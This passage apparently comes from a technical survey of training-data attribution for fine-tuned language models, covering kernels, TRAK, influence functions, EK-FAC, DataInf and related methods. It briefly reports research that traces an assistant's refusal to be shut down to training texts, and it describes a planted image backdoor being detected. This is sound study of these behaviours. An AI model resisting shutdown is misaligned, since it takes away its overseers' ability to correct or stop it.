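Adam changes the kernel because its early steps depend mainly on the signs of the gradient's entries. Malladi and colleagues therefore derived a kernel that multiplies the query's gradient by the signs of the training example's gradient. This kernel applies only early in training, before Adam's running averages have built up a long history.

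### Adapters, longer runs and larger models

Low-rank adapters approximately preserve the kernel if their rank is high enough. At the start of training, one of an adapter's two matrices is random and the other is zero. The adapter's gradient is then a random projection of the full gradient, and random projections roughly preserve dot products. Malladi and colleagues used this to prove that fine-tuning with adapters follows nearly the same kernel as full fine-tuning. The result is useful only if full fine-tuning is in the kernel regime.

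Rahimi Afzal and colleagues do not assume that it is. They add a penalty, λ/2 times the squared distance between the current and pretrained parameters, which pulls the model back towards its starting point. For a squared loss, they prove that after training for a time t this distance is at most:

$$\|\theta_t - \theta_0\| \le C\,\frac{1-e^{-\lambda t}}{\lambda}$$

The constant C depends on the pretrained model's error and on how sensitive its outputs are to the parameters. With the penalty, the distance is at most C/λ. Without it, the limit is Ct, which grows with training time t. Even with the penalty, the paper's bound on the difference between the real and linearised models' outputs keeps growing, so the guarantee weakens over a long run. Too strong a penalty also hurt performance in the paper's experiments with adapters, so a developer who uses the penalty to make fine-tuning more linear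 may have to accept a worse model.

The evidence for larger models is mixed. Kowsher and Chen fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B and found a mean weight drift below 0.011 in every parameter group. They take this as support for the kernel regime, but the evidence is indirect, because small changes to eight billion parameters can together change the gradients substantially. They use the kernel to make predictions about how to design training and do not regard it as an exact description.

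*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) measured how much the eNTK changed during training, using 256 samples and some of the layers of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers, left the eNTK almost unchanged. SFT changed it more, and by amounts that varied more between examples. A fixed kernel therefore seems less reliable for SFT than for reinforcement learning, at least in this model. A developer can check whether a fixed kernel works for a particular run by comparing the fine-tuned model's outputs with those of the linearised model at the same parameters.

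### The path kernel

If the kernel changes, an exact formula still exists. Pedro Domingos derived it in 2020, and Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, give a formula equivalent to:

$$f(x;\theta_T) - f(x;\theta_0) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \int_0^T \frac{g_i(t)}{n}\, K_t(x_i,x)\,dt$$

Here n is the number of training examples, K_t is the eNTK at time t, and gᵢ(t) measures how much the loss on example i changes with the model's output on it. The proof applies the chain rule at each instant and adds up the results. The integral of K_t over the whole run is the path kernel. TracIn's ideal form is the same kind of sum, but over separate training steps and with the test loss as the output.

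The exact formula takes a lot of computation because it needs the gradients of the query and of every training example at every moment of training. For 5,900 examples and 1,000 steps on the full dataset, that means 5.9 million training gradients, compared with 5,900 for a fixed kernel.

Unlike a fixed kernel, the path kernel cannot be used to predict the result of training on a different dataset. Removing an example would change the path that training takes, and with it the kernels and the errors on all the remaining examples. The formula fully accounts for a finished run, but finding out what would have happened without the example still requires retraining. The formula is also not an ordinary kernel regression, because the weight on each training example depends on the query.

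Domingos's formula is exact only when training takes infinitely small steps on the full dataset. Guo and colleagues extend it to random batches and to optimizers including Adam. With Adam, the kernel weights each parameter according to the size of its recent gradients. Their version gives the average output over random choices of batches, with an error proportional to the learning rate. It assumes a smooth network, which excludes networks with the common ReLU activation.

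### TRAK

*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023), short for "Tracing with the Randomly-projected After Kernel", returns to a fixed kernel but computes it after training. The linear approximation then has to hold only between the trained model and the models that slightly different data would produce, not back to the pretrained model.

TRAK first replaces the network with a logistic regression. TRAK's query is the log-odds of the correct answer, f = log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the answer's probability. The cross-entropy loss −log p then equals log(1 + e^(−f)), the logistic regression loss. Linearising f around the final parameters gives a regression whose input features are the gradients of f at those parameters.

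These gradients are too long to store for every example. At four bytes per number, one gradient of a seven-billion-parameter model takes 28 gigabytes. TRAK shortens each gradient by multiplying it by a random matrix. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma (1984) guarantees that this roughly preserves dot products with high probability. A projected gradient of 10,240 numbers takes about 41 kilobytes.

Next comes the regression itself. TRAK does not have to fit it, because the network's final parameters serve as the solution. Statisticians already had a formula for estimating how removing one example changes a logistic regression, based on a single step of Newton's method. Park and colleagues dropped two terms that had little effect on the estimates, which leaves this score for training example i:

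$$\tau_i = \phi(x)^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\phi_i\,(1-p_i)$$

Here φ(x) and φᵢ are the projected gradients of the query and the training example, and Φ contains those of all the training examples. The factor 1 − pᵢ is close to zero if the model already gives the example's correct answer a high probability. The inverse matrix reduces the weight of gradient directions that are strong across the training set, so a match in a rare direction counts for more. It also approximates the inverse Hessian, which connects TRAK to influence functions. A positive score means the example raises the query's log-odds.

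Chance also affects the outcome of training, so Park and colleagues trained several models, each on a different random subset of the data, and TRAK averages over them. The subsets also help with near-duplicate examples, since some models are trained on one copy without the other. For numerical stability, TRAK averages the factors 1 − pᵢ separately from the rest of the formula and multiplies the two averages.

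The last step moves every score towards zero by a fixed amount and sets the smallest ones to zero. This step relies on an earlier finding that each output depends on only a few training examples. The researchers choose the amount that makes the scores best predict the outputs of models trained on subsets of the training data.

In one case, a BERT model had to judge whether a sentence answered a question about the musical genre of the band Lindisfarne. The training example with the highest TRAK score contained a question about the genre of music at a nightclub. On average, TRAK predicted the outputs of retrained models about as well as a method that used more than 100 times as much computation. Training several models is still expensive for a developer with a large language model, but the developer can use checkpoints from one run instead.

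### Kernel surrogates and Shapley values

A simpler way to test a kernel is to build a complete substitute for the network from it. In *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks*, Engel, Wang and colleagues (2023) fitted linear classifiers whose input features were kernel similarities to each training example. They computed the kernel from the trained network, summed it over classes, and normalised it so that every input has a similarity of 1 with itself. Each classifier's output is exactly a sum of one term per training example.

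They then compared each substitute's probability for the correct class with the network's own, using Kendall's rank correlation. For BERT-base, fine-tuned to judge whether sentences are grammatically acceptable, the correlation was about 0.8. It was about 0.5 without the normalisation, and 0.52 with a kernel built only from the network's final internal representation. All three substitutes had almost the same test accuracy as BERT, so accuracy would not have distinguished them. Random projection hardly changed the correlation, but cut the time to compute the kernel from 1,200 hours to 22 minutes.

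A kernel can match a model's outputs and still get the contributions of the training examples wrong. Engel and colleagues came closer to testing these contributions with an image classifier. They added a yellow square to a tenth of the training images and changed the labels of those images to one target class. They then flagged a test image as altered if at least three of the five most similar training images had the square. This caught every altered test image with almost no false alarms. However, a bright square with a consistent label is easier to trace than a habit that a language model picks up from varied text.

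Engel and colleagues also found that contributions were spread over many examples, and warned that showing only the top few can mislead. This seems to conflict with TRAK's last step, which assumes that few examples matter. Part of the disagreement may come from Engel and colleagues' normalisation, which they believe spreads the contributions out. The two methods also measure different things. Many examples can contribute to an output even if removing most of them would hardly change it.

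The fixed kernel also makes it practical to calculate Shapley values, which come from game theory. An example's Shapley value is the change in the output from adding that example, averaged over every order in which the training examples could be added. In the three-parameter model, adding A first raises the output on the query by 1.5, and then adding B lowers it by 0.5. If B is added first, the output doesn't change, and adding A then raises it by 1. Averaging over the two orders gives Shapley values of 1.25 for A and −0.25 for B. Shapley values divide credit among near copies, whose leave-one-out effects can all be close to zero.

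Normally, each time an example is added in each order, the model would have to be fine-tuned again. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Helpful or Harmful Data?*, avoid this with FreeShap. They compute the pretrained model's eNTK once. For each subset, they take the matching rows and columns, solve the kernel regression and record the change in test accuracy. They then average these changes over a sample of random orders.

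The FreeShap paper focuses on whether a score keeps its sign when the rest of the dataset changes. It proves, under assumptions such as that an example matters less as the dataset grows, that the upper limit on the chance of a wrong sign is no higher for Shapley values than for leave-one-out effects. This does not guarantee fewer errors, but Shapley values were also more robust in the paper's experiments. FreeShap still inherits the kernel's mistakes. On a task like MNLI, where kernel regression performs much worse than fine-tuning, its scores may describe the kernel model better than the fine-tuned one.

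### The symmetry test

The one-step estimate is symmetric, so a small gradient descent step on example A changes the loss on B as much as a step on B would change the loss on A. With a fixed kernel, the link between the two outputs stays equally strong in both directions during longer training. Full runs on A and B can still have different effects, because the model may have more to learn from one example than from the other. In the three-parameter model, training on A alone raises B's output by 1.5, but training on B alone changes nothing.

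The influence between two examples should sometimes be asymmetric. Training on a clear example should help a model with a blurred one more than the reverse. Similarly, "all mammals have hearts" implies that elephants have hearts, but elephants having hearts implies little about mammals in general. Matelsky, Ungar and Kording (2024), in *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning*, tested for symmetry by training on one example at a time and measuring the change in loss on all the others.

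In one experiment, a small image network that had learned to classify clothing was fine-tuned on single handwritten digits. Training on one image affected the network's output on another about as much as the reverse, and the effects were strongest between images of the same digit. This rough symmetry also held between noisy and clean images.

They then fine-tuned Phi-3, a 3.8-billion-parameter language model, on statements about invented things, such as "a klarbu is a pimjon". They describe the effects as generally asymmetric, though elsewhere they call them symmetric. The effects did not follow the logic of the statements. After training on "A is bigger than B" and "B is bigger than C" as separate examples, the model was as likely to produce "C is bigger than A" as "A is bigger than C". When the researchers put the information in the prompt instead, the effects were more asymmetric in every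 set of statements and followed the logic better.

Asymmetry in Phi-3 would not prove that fine-tuning had left the kernel regime. Malladi and colleagues' kernel for Adam is asymmetric even when it stays fixed, because it uses the full gradient of one example but only the signs of the other example's gradient. The symmetry in the image network also does not prove that its kernel was fixed. Training on a single example takes only a few steps, and almost any network trained by plain gradient descent would look symmetric when its weights change so little.

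## Influence functions and the correction for curvature

Gradient similarity measures how strongly a training example's gradient pushes the parameters, but not how far they would move if training continued. The gradients of the other examples oppose that movement, and the curvature of the training loss determines how strongly. Influence functions correct for this. They require only the final model and its training data, not earlier checkpoints.

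### Deriving the formula

Write J(θ) for the total training loss, which is the sum of the losses on all the examples plus any penalty on large parameters. If training has reached a minimum θ̂, the slope of J there is zero. Now give one example z a little extra weight ε. The minimum moves to a new point θ̂(ε), where the slope of the new total is again zero:

$$\nabla J(\hat\theta(\varepsilon)) + \varepsilon\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta(\varepsilon)) = 0$$

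Differentiating with respect to ε and then setting ε to zero gives:

$$H\,\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\varepsilon} + \nabla L(z,\hat\theta) = 0$$

H is the Hessian of J at θ̂. Solving for the movement of the parameters and multiplying by the query's gradient gives the influence score:

$$\text{score}(z) = -\nabla q(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

In the model that predicts the mean of 1, 2 and 9, each example adds 1 to the Hessian, so H = 3. The gradient on the 9 is −5, so its score is 5/3, the same 1.67 as before.

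Without H⁻¹, the formula would be the one-step estimate with a learning rate of 1. Multiplying by H⁻¹ divides the gradient's component along each eigenvector of the Hessian by the corresponding eigenvalue, which is the curvature of the loss in that direction. Where the curvature is high, a small move raises the total loss a lot, so extra weight on one example barely shifts the minimum. A gradient component of the same size shifts it much further where the curvature is low.

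### A ridge regression with two parameters

Ridge regression is linear regression with a penalty on large parameters. Suppose a ridge model predicts θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, the loss on each point is half the squared error, and the penalty is half of θ₁² + θ₂². Nine training points have the input (1, 0). Eight of them have the target 1, and the other, A, has the target 0. A tenth point, C, has the input (0, 1) and the target 1.6. The query is the prediction at (1, 1).

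Each of the nine points adds 1 to the curvature for θ₁, and the penalty adds 1 more, for a total of 10. C and the penalty make the curvature for θ₂ equal to 2. Training settles at θ₁ = 8/10 and θ₂ = 1.6/2, both 0.8, so the query's value is 1.6.

| | A | C |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of its loss | (0.8, 0) | (0, −0.8) |
| Dot product with the query's gradient | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| Curvature in its direction | 10 | 2 |
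| Influence score | −0.08 | +0.40 |
| Predicted change in the query if we remove it | +0.08 | −0.40 |
| Actual change after retraining | +0.089 | −0.80 |

The gradient dot products for A and C are equal in size and opposite in sign. But eight other points hold θ₁ in place, while only C pulls θ₂ away from zero, so the influence function gives C five times as much influence as A. This order is correct, but the predicted change for C is only half the actual change.

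### The leverage factor

The prediction is too small because the formula keeps the Hessian fixed. Removing C also removes its contribution to the curvature, so θ₂ moves further than predicted. A step of Newton's method on the loss without C accounts for this by moving to the minimum of a quadratic approximation to that loss.

Let g be the gradient of the removed example's loss. The gradients at θ̂ add up to zero, so the gradient of the remaining loss is −g. In this model, g is a multiple of the example's input x, and the example contributes xxᵀ to the Hessian. The Newton step therefore changes the parameters by (H − xxᵀ)⁻¹g. To simplify this, multiply out:

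$$(H - xx^\top)H^{-1}x = x - x\,(x^\top H^{-1}x) = (1-h)\,x, \qquad h = x^\top H^{-1}x$$

It follows that:

$$(H - xx^\top)^{-1}g = \frac{H^{-1}g}{1-h}$$

The number h is the example's leverage, which in this model is the share of the curvature in the example's direction that comes from the example itself. A has a leverage of 0.1, so its predicted change becomes 0.08/0.9 = 0.089. C has a leverage of 0.5, so its predicted change becomes −0.40/0.5 = −0.80. Both now match retraining exactly because the loss is quadratic. The 9 in the earlier model has a leverage of 1/3, so its predicted change goes from −1.67 to −2.5, the true value.

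In *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025), Rubinstein and Hopkins apply this correction more widely. They trained logistic regressions on fixed features of images, emails and sounds, removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples, and refitted the models. The rescaled predictions closely matched the results, while ordinary influence functions usually underestimated them. On a dataset with 2,048 features and 1,800 examples, ordinary influence functions were accurate only with a strong penalty.

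Fine-tuning also has far more parameters than examples, so one example may be the only one that constrains some direction. However, these experiments used fixed features, whereas fine-tuning changes them. The rescaling misses interactions within a group because it adds up the separate effects of removing each example. If the ridge data contained two copies of C, removing both would lower the query by 1.07, but the rescaled predictions would add up to a drop of only 0.53.

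### Assumptions that neural networks break

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum. A network with more parameters than examples can usually fit its data in many ways, so the loss is flat in some directions. The Hessian then has zero eigenvalues, so it has no inverse. Retraining from a different starting point can also lead to a different solution.

The influence function formula also assumes that training has reached the minimum. Developers often stop earlier, to save computation or avoid overfitting. The gradient of the total loss is then nonzero, and the Hessian can have negative eigenvalues. Dividing by a negative eigenvalue would reverse the sign of an example's effect along the corresponding eigenvector.

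*MAGIC* (2025) notes that influence functions have an accurate closed form when training minimises a convex loss, but not in deep learning. One alternative called unrolling differentiates through the steps of the training run.

The usual remedy is to replace H with G + λI, where G is the Gauss–Newton Hessian and λ is a small positive number called the damping. G treats the network's outputs as linear in the parameters but keeps the curvature of the loss with respect to those outputs. For the losses developers normally use, G has no negative eigenvalues, so adding λ to each eigenvalue makes them all positive and guarantees that the inverse exists.

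Damping also changes the scores. In the ridge example, without damping, C's score is five times A's. With λ = 10 it is 1.7 times A's, and with λ = 100 the two are almost equal. Very strong damping therefore turns influence functions back into gradient dot products. Many researchers follow Grosse and colleagues and set each layer's damping to a tenth of the average eigenvalue.

### What the damped formula estimates

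Damping is equivalent to adding a penalty on the distance from the finished model. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) examined how much this and other departures from the derivation matter by dividing the difference between influence estimates and leave-one-out retraining into five parts.

| Part | Cause |
|---|---|
| Warm-start gap | Retraining begins from the original starting point, but the formula describes a move away from the finished model |
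| Proximity gap | Damping holds the parameters near the finished model |
| Non-convergence gap | An unfinished model would change with more training even if the data stayed the same |
| Linearisation error | The formula treats the model's response as a straight line |
| Solver error | The software only approximates the inverse |

In the neural networks, the warm-start, proximity and non-convergence gaps were larger than the linearisation and solver errors. In a two-layer transformer that Bae and colleagues stopped training early to avoid overfitting, the non-convergence gap was the largest. Most of the mismatch therefore comes from estimating a different quantity rather than from linearisation or solver error.

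They call this quantity the proximal Bregman response function. If θₛ stands for the finished parameters and f for the network's outputs, the response to removing z is the θ that minimises:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_i\big(f(\theta,x_i),\,f(\theta_s,x_i)\big) \;-\; \varepsilon\,L(z,\theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|\theta-\theta_s\|^2$$

N is the number of training examples, and ε is 1/N when z is removed entirely. D, in the first term, is the Bregman divergence, which measures how far the new outputs are from the finished model's outputs. With cross-entropy, the first term acts like training the model to reproduce its own predictions. The middle term raises the loss on z, and the last term keeps the parameters close to the finished model's values. The result describes how the finished model would change if its loss on z had to rise while everything else changed as little as possible.

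To test this, Bae and colleagues removed random examples, one at a time, from the training data of networks that classify handwritten digits. They compared the change in test loss estimated by influence functions with three measured versions of that change. The table gives the correlations.

| Network | Retraining from the original start | Retraining from the finished model | Proximal Bregman response |
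|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hidden-layer network | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The contrast is large, but each correlation comes from only about 20 removals, and the rank correlations with the proximal response were lower for some networks (0.52 for LeNet). These networks also started from random parameters, whereas fine-tuning starts from a pretrained model, so retraining may end closer to the original result and the warm-start gap may be smaller.

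### Is the proximal response still useful?

In 2020 Basu, Pope and Feizi concluded from comparisons with retraining that influence functions in deep learning are fragile. Bae and colleagues disagree, arguing that most uses do not require the exact effect of retraining. For instance, someone can search for mislabelled examples by finding those with the largest effect on the finished model, and the proximal response also identifies these.

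The main objection is that forgetting an example is different from never having learned it. Suppose an early example taught the model a skill that it then used to learn from later ones. Raising the loss on that example at the end, while holding the other outputs in place, would leave most of the skill intact. Grosse and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the 2022 paper, partly agree. They expect influence functions to miss nonlinear events in training, such as the formation of complex circuits or the reorganisation of the model's internal representations. They checked their estimates against the proximal response, but left open how well that response describes training.

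Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) give a newer defence of influence functions in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*. They study how the data affect the distribution of models that training can produce from different random starting values and batches. In this framework, influence functions can be derived as a limit of unrolling without assuming that the loss is convex. This gives the formula a better theoretical basis, but a real fine-tuning run may be far from the limit.

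The proximal response is a reasonable way to choose which of 100,000 examples to read first. But a developer who wants to know what would happen if they deleted those examples and fine-tuned again needs evidence from retraining.

### Iterative solvers

The Hessian of a model with seven billion parameters has 4.9 × 10¹⁹ entries. At four bytes each, they would fill about 200 million terabytes. Software therefore solves the equation (G + λI)v = ∇q for v without building the matrix. The solver needs only products of G with a vector, each of which takes about as much computation as a gradient. The software then takes the dot product of v with each training gradient, so it solves the equation only once per query, however many training examples there are.

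The conjugate gradient method improves an initial guess step by step, choosing each new direction so that it doesn't undo earlier progress. Each step normally uses the whole training set. LiSSA, which Koh and Liang found more practical, uses small random batches instead:

$$r_j = \nabla q + \big(I - \alpha(\tilde G + \lambda I)\big)\,r_{j-1}, \qquad r_0 = \nabla q$$

G̃ is the estimate of G from one batch, and α is a small constant that keeps the process stable. After enough steps, αrⱼ is close to the solution. In the ridge example with α = 0.1 and the exact Hessian, the component for θ₁ is correct from the start, while the component for θ₂ reaches 74% of its correct value after five steps and 91% after ten. Components in flat directions converge slowly, so stopping early underestimates them, as extra damping would. LiSSA often needs thousands of steps for accurate results.

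In *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) timed these methods on a language model with only about 1.6 million parameters. Scoring 500 training examples for one query took 15 minutes with conjugate gradients and 75 minutes with LiSSA. EK-FAC took 70 minutes to prepare and then 3.6 seconds per query, so its total time was the lowest from about the fifth query onward.

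### EK-FAC step by step

EK-FAC stands for eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature. Thomas George and colleagues introduced it in 2018 to speed up training, and Grosse and colleagues first applied it to influence functions. It replaces G with a matrix that is easy to invert:

1. Treat each linear layer separately, ignoring interactions between parameters in different layers.
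2. Run the model on training texts, but sample the target tokens from its own predictions. For language models, the average of the squared gradients computed this way (the Fisher information matrix) equals G.
3. For each token, record the layer's input a and the gradient δ of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The gradient for the layer's weights is the product of the two. Average aaᵀ to obtain a matrix A, and δδᵀ to obtain a matrix S.
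4. Approximate the layer's part of G by the Kronecker product A ⊗ S, which multiplies every entry of A by every entry of S. This would be exact if the inputs and output gradients were independent.
5. Find the eigenvectors of A and S. Combining them in pairs gives the eigenvectors of A ⊗ S.
6. Measure the mean squared gradient along each combined eigenvector, and use these values as the eigenvalues.

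The inverse then takes only a few matrix multiplications:

$$(G+\lambda I)^{-1}v \approx Q\,(\Lambda+\lambda I)^{-1}\,Q^\top v, \qquad Q = Q_A\otimes Q_S$$

Q_A and Q_S hold the eigenvectors of A and S, and Λ holds the measured eigenvalues. The formula rotates the query's gradient into the eigenvector directions, divides each component by its damped curvature, and rotates the result back.

A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights, so its part of G has 281 trillion entries, while A and S together have only 33.6 million.

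Correcting the eigenvalues matters for language because the tokens in a text are related. The curvature would grow in proportion to the length of the text if the tokens' gradients were independent, and with the square of the length if they were identical. Grosse and colleagues suggest that gradients related to grammar may be closer to independent and those related to topic closer to identical. They fit A and S as if tokens were independent, but measure the eigenvalues using gradients summed over the whole text. This accounts for these differences along the chosen eigenvectors, which may still point in the wrong directions.

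EK-FAC needs a lot of memory. For a layer with M inputs and P outputs, it stores M/P + P/M + 1 extra numbers per weight. That is 3 for a square layer and 5.25 for one with four times as many inputs as outputs, or the reverse. Low-rank adapter matrices are much further from square, and one with 4,096 inputs and 8 outputs requires 513 extra numbers per weight, but only about 17 million in total.

### The first results on large models

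Grosse and colleagues applied EK-FAC to models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. They computed influence only through the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which hold most of a transformer's parameters, and used a further approximation within each layer for the largest models. In tests that included the 810-million-parameter model, EK-FAC matched the proximal response about as well as LiSSA and better than gradient dot products did.

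Computing training gradients then took the most compute. Grosse and colleagues sometimes kept only the 10,000 texts that shared the most distinctive words with the query. This reduces computation, but it misses influence between texts that express similar ideas in different words. They also scanned about 10 million unfiltered texts for many queries at once. To hold hundreds of query gradients in memory, they compressed each layer's gradient to a matrix of rank 32, with little effect on the scores.

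When the query was the assistant's refusal to be shut down, the most influential training texts for the smallest model shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the refusal but had little to do with its meaning. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential text was a science fiction scene in which a crew prepares to leave behind a computer named Hal. Other queries showed the same shift from shared words to shared themes as the models grew.

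Influence was concentrated, but no single text dominated. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of texts accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. Grosse and colleagues examined eight queries in this way and estimated that no text raised the log-probability of the answer by as much as 1. A developer may therefore not find one text that is mainly responsible for an output, although a small fine-tuning dataset could behave differently from pretraining data.

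Texts had significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer, and the influence fell almost to zero when the order was reversed. This fits Matelsky and colleagues' later finding that Phi-3 did not learn the logical implications of the statements it trained on.

### DataInf for adapters

Kwon, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *DataInf*, propose a cheaper formula for models fine-tuned with adapters. They approximate each layer's curvature by the average of ggᵀ over the training examples, where g is an example's gradient for that layer. Inverting this average is expensive, so they invert each example's own matrix and average the results:

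$$\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i g_i^\top + \lambda I\Big)^{-1} \approx\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(g_i g_i^\top + \lambda I\big)^{-1} = \frac{1}{n\lambda}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(I - \frac{g_i g_i^\top}{\lambda + \|g_i\|^2}\Big)$$

The right-hand side needs only dot products between gradients. For a layer with D parameters, memory grows in proportion to D, rather than D² as in the exact calculation, and computing time no longer includes a D³ term.

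Swapping the inverse and the average is an approximation. Suppose half of the training gradients point in one direction, the rest are divided equally among 50 others, and all have length 1. With the damping that Kwon and colleagues use, the exact inverse gives each rare direction 42 times as much weight as the common one, while DataInf gives it only twice as much. When gradients point in many directions, DataInf can therefore correct for curvature much less than it should.

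Kwon and colleagues prove that DataInf's error is at most proportional to the square of the number of parameters in a layer. Adapter layers are small, so they recommend the method for adapters. They compared it with exact influence functions on RoBERTa-large, using adapters of ranks 1, 2 and 4. DataInf agreed with the exact scores better than LiSSA or gradient dot products did, but the agreement generally declined as the rank rose. Many adapters have ranks above 4, so these tests cover only the easier cases. Kwon and colleagues also applied DataInf to Llama-2-13B-chat.

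### Storing compressed gradients

A developer who wants to reuse the training gradients for many queries has to compress them heavily before storing them. TRAK compresses them with a single random matrix, which becomes too large when the layers are big.

LoGRA and TrackStar instead multiply each layer's gradient by a small random matrix on each side. This can reduce a 4,096 × 4,096 gradient to 64 × 64, or 4,096 numbers. The two random matrices together have about half a million entries, while a single matrix that compressed the flattened gradient to the same size would have 69 billion. Both methods then estimate and invert the curvature of the compressed gradients, one layer at a time.

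Larger compressed gradients give more accurate scores but take longer to load. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) found that LoGRA spent 96% of its time loading gradients when it compared 1,000 queries with 233,000 training examples. LoRIF stores each compressed layer gradient as the product of two thin matrices. For a 64 × 64 gradient, this can replace 4,096 numbers with two lists of 64. LoRIF also keeps only the directions with the strongest curvature and sets the curvature in the others to zero, leaving only the damping. Together, these changes cut the comparison from 211 seconds to 7. The largest test used Apertus, a 70-billion-parameter model, and 3.8 million SFT examples.

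Another approach is to store each number less precisely. Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026), in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, first divide each gradient by the square root of the damped curvature, using EK-FAC, so that the influence score is a dot product between two transformed gradients. They then keep only the directions in which the training gradients are largest, and store only the sign of each remaining number, plus one average size per layer. They keep the query's gradient at full precision.

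For OLMo 2 32B, this reduces the storage per training example from 62.4 gigabytes to 115.6 kilobytes. Processing an example takes about a quarter of a second on one Nvidia B200 graphics processor. A million examples would take nearly three days and fill 116 gigabytes. The method also needs a matrix of about one gigabyte for each of the model's 448 linear layers, so a developer with a small dataset would use far more space for these matrices than for the gradients.

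On GPT-2, the scores predicted the results of retraining better than scores from other compression methods did, even when those methods used 16 times as much storage. Retraining the OLMo models would have taken too much compute, so Heo and colleagues measured only how closely the rankings agreed with EK-FAC's. This test would not reveal any mistakes EK-FAC makes on these models.

### Bayesian influence functions

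It is also possible to estimate influence without computing the Hessian at all. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, add random noise to the parameters while training continues, and use a penalty to keep them near the finished model. This produces many slightly different models. The influence of an example z is then:

$$\text{score}(z) = -\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(L(z,\theta),\, q(\theta)\big)$$

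The covariance is across the sampled models. The score is positive if the query's value tends to be higher in models with lower loss on z. Parameters vary more in flat directions than in steep ones, so the sampling automatically accounts for curvature.

In the ridge example, the samples would follow a normal distribution centred on (0.8, 0.8), with variances of 1/10 for θ₁ and 1/2 for θ₂. The covariances then give −0.08 for A and +0.40 for C, exactly the same scores as the influence function gives. In more complicated models, the covariance also reflects changes in curvature around the minimum, which the ordinary formula leaves out.

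The method has no preparation stage, but each sampled model has to process every training example and query. With 2,000 sampled models and 25,000 training examples, that means 50 million passes, though these don't require computing gradients. The method is most efficient for small searches. When Kreer and colleagues compared 400 texts with 18 queries, it was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC on the largest Pythia models they tested. On a small image network, EK-FAC was about five times faster. The method can also score every pair of tokens at once. In Pythia-2.8B, it linked words to their translations, such as "She" to "elle".

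The Bayesian influence function is so far less convincing for fine-tuning. On a fine-tuned Pythia-14M, it predicted the results of retraining less well than EK-FAC. Kreer and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of sampling from language models. In slides for a conference talk, *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-free Data Attribution*, Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026) list model size (about three billion parameters) and the choice of settings among the current limitations.

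### Tracing a fine-tuned answer back to pretraining

Sometimes an answer comes from the pretraining data. If a model keeps its output vocabulary during fine-tuning, as chat models do, one can apply the ordinary formula to the fine-tuned model and score pretraining texts as if they were fine-tuning data. This ignores that the model had different parameters when it trained on those texts. The method also fails if fine-tuning replaces the output layer, because the model's loss on ordinary text is then undefined.

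Bao and colleagues connect the two stages by assuming that fine-tuning minimises its own loss plus a penalty, α/2 times the squared distance from the pretrained parameters. Extra weight on a pretraining text shifts the pretrained parameters, and the penalty passes part of this shift on to the fine-tuned model. Differentiating both optimality conditions gives:

$$\text{score}(z) = -\alpha\,\nabla q(\theta_{\text{ft}})^\top\,(H_{\text{ft}}+\alpha I)^{-1}\,H_{\text{pt}}^{-1}\,\nabla L_{\text{pt}}(z,\theta_{\text{pt}})$$

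The subscripts "pt" and "ft" stand for pretraining and fine-tuning. Bao and colleagues leave out the factor α, which doesn't affect the ranking. The inverse of the pretraining Hessian determines how far the text moved the pretrained model. The other inverse determines how much of that movement remains after fine-tuning. With α = 1, all of the movement remains in a direction where the fine-tuning loss is flat, but a tenth remains where its curvature is 9.

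Real fine-tuning usually has no such penalty, so Bao and colleagues checked whether adding one would make much difference. In two pairs of models, fine-tuning had moved the parameters by at most 8% of their original length. At the strength they use, the penalty would have added only 0.018 to a final loss of 1.61 in one pair and 0.005 to a loss of 0.82 in the other. The penalty is therefore compatible with the fine-tuned models, but this doesn't show that fine-tuning behaves as if the penalty were there.

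They then asked BLOOMZ-560m factual questions, such as where a person was born, and ranked sentences from a collection, some of which stated the answer. With weak damping, the two-stage score ranked the sentences that stated the answer higher than the ordinary influence function, gradient dot products or word overlap did. With the strongest damping tested, the gradient-based methods differed little. Even the best scores were far from perfect. The model also did not necessarily learn a fact from the sentence that states it, so the test measures retrieval better than it measures influence.

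In a demonstration, the fine-tuned model dolly-v2-3b answered that fortune cookies originated in China. The Wikipedia article with the highest score was on the right subject but contradicted this answer. It states that fortune cookies are not a Chinese tradition and that a very similar bakery product existed in Kyoto in the 19th century. The article was relevant partly because Bao and colleagues had already narrowed the search to texts similar in meaning to the query.

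## Tracking influence through the training run

An influence function evaluated at the final parameters gives two identical examples the same score, even if the model trained on one in the first step and the other in the last. The formula describes a minimum of the training loss, and a minimum doesn't depend on the path that led to it. Fine-tuning often lasts only a few hundred steps, and developers often stop it before it converges. When they do, the final parameters still depend on the order of the examples and the number of steps.

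Unrolled differentiation keeps this information by treating the whole run as a single calculation of the query's value from the training examples' weights, and differentiating that calculation with respect to those weights.

### The derivative over two steps

Suppose training takes one step on example a and then one on example b. Give a the weight 1 + ε, and let the subscripts count steps:

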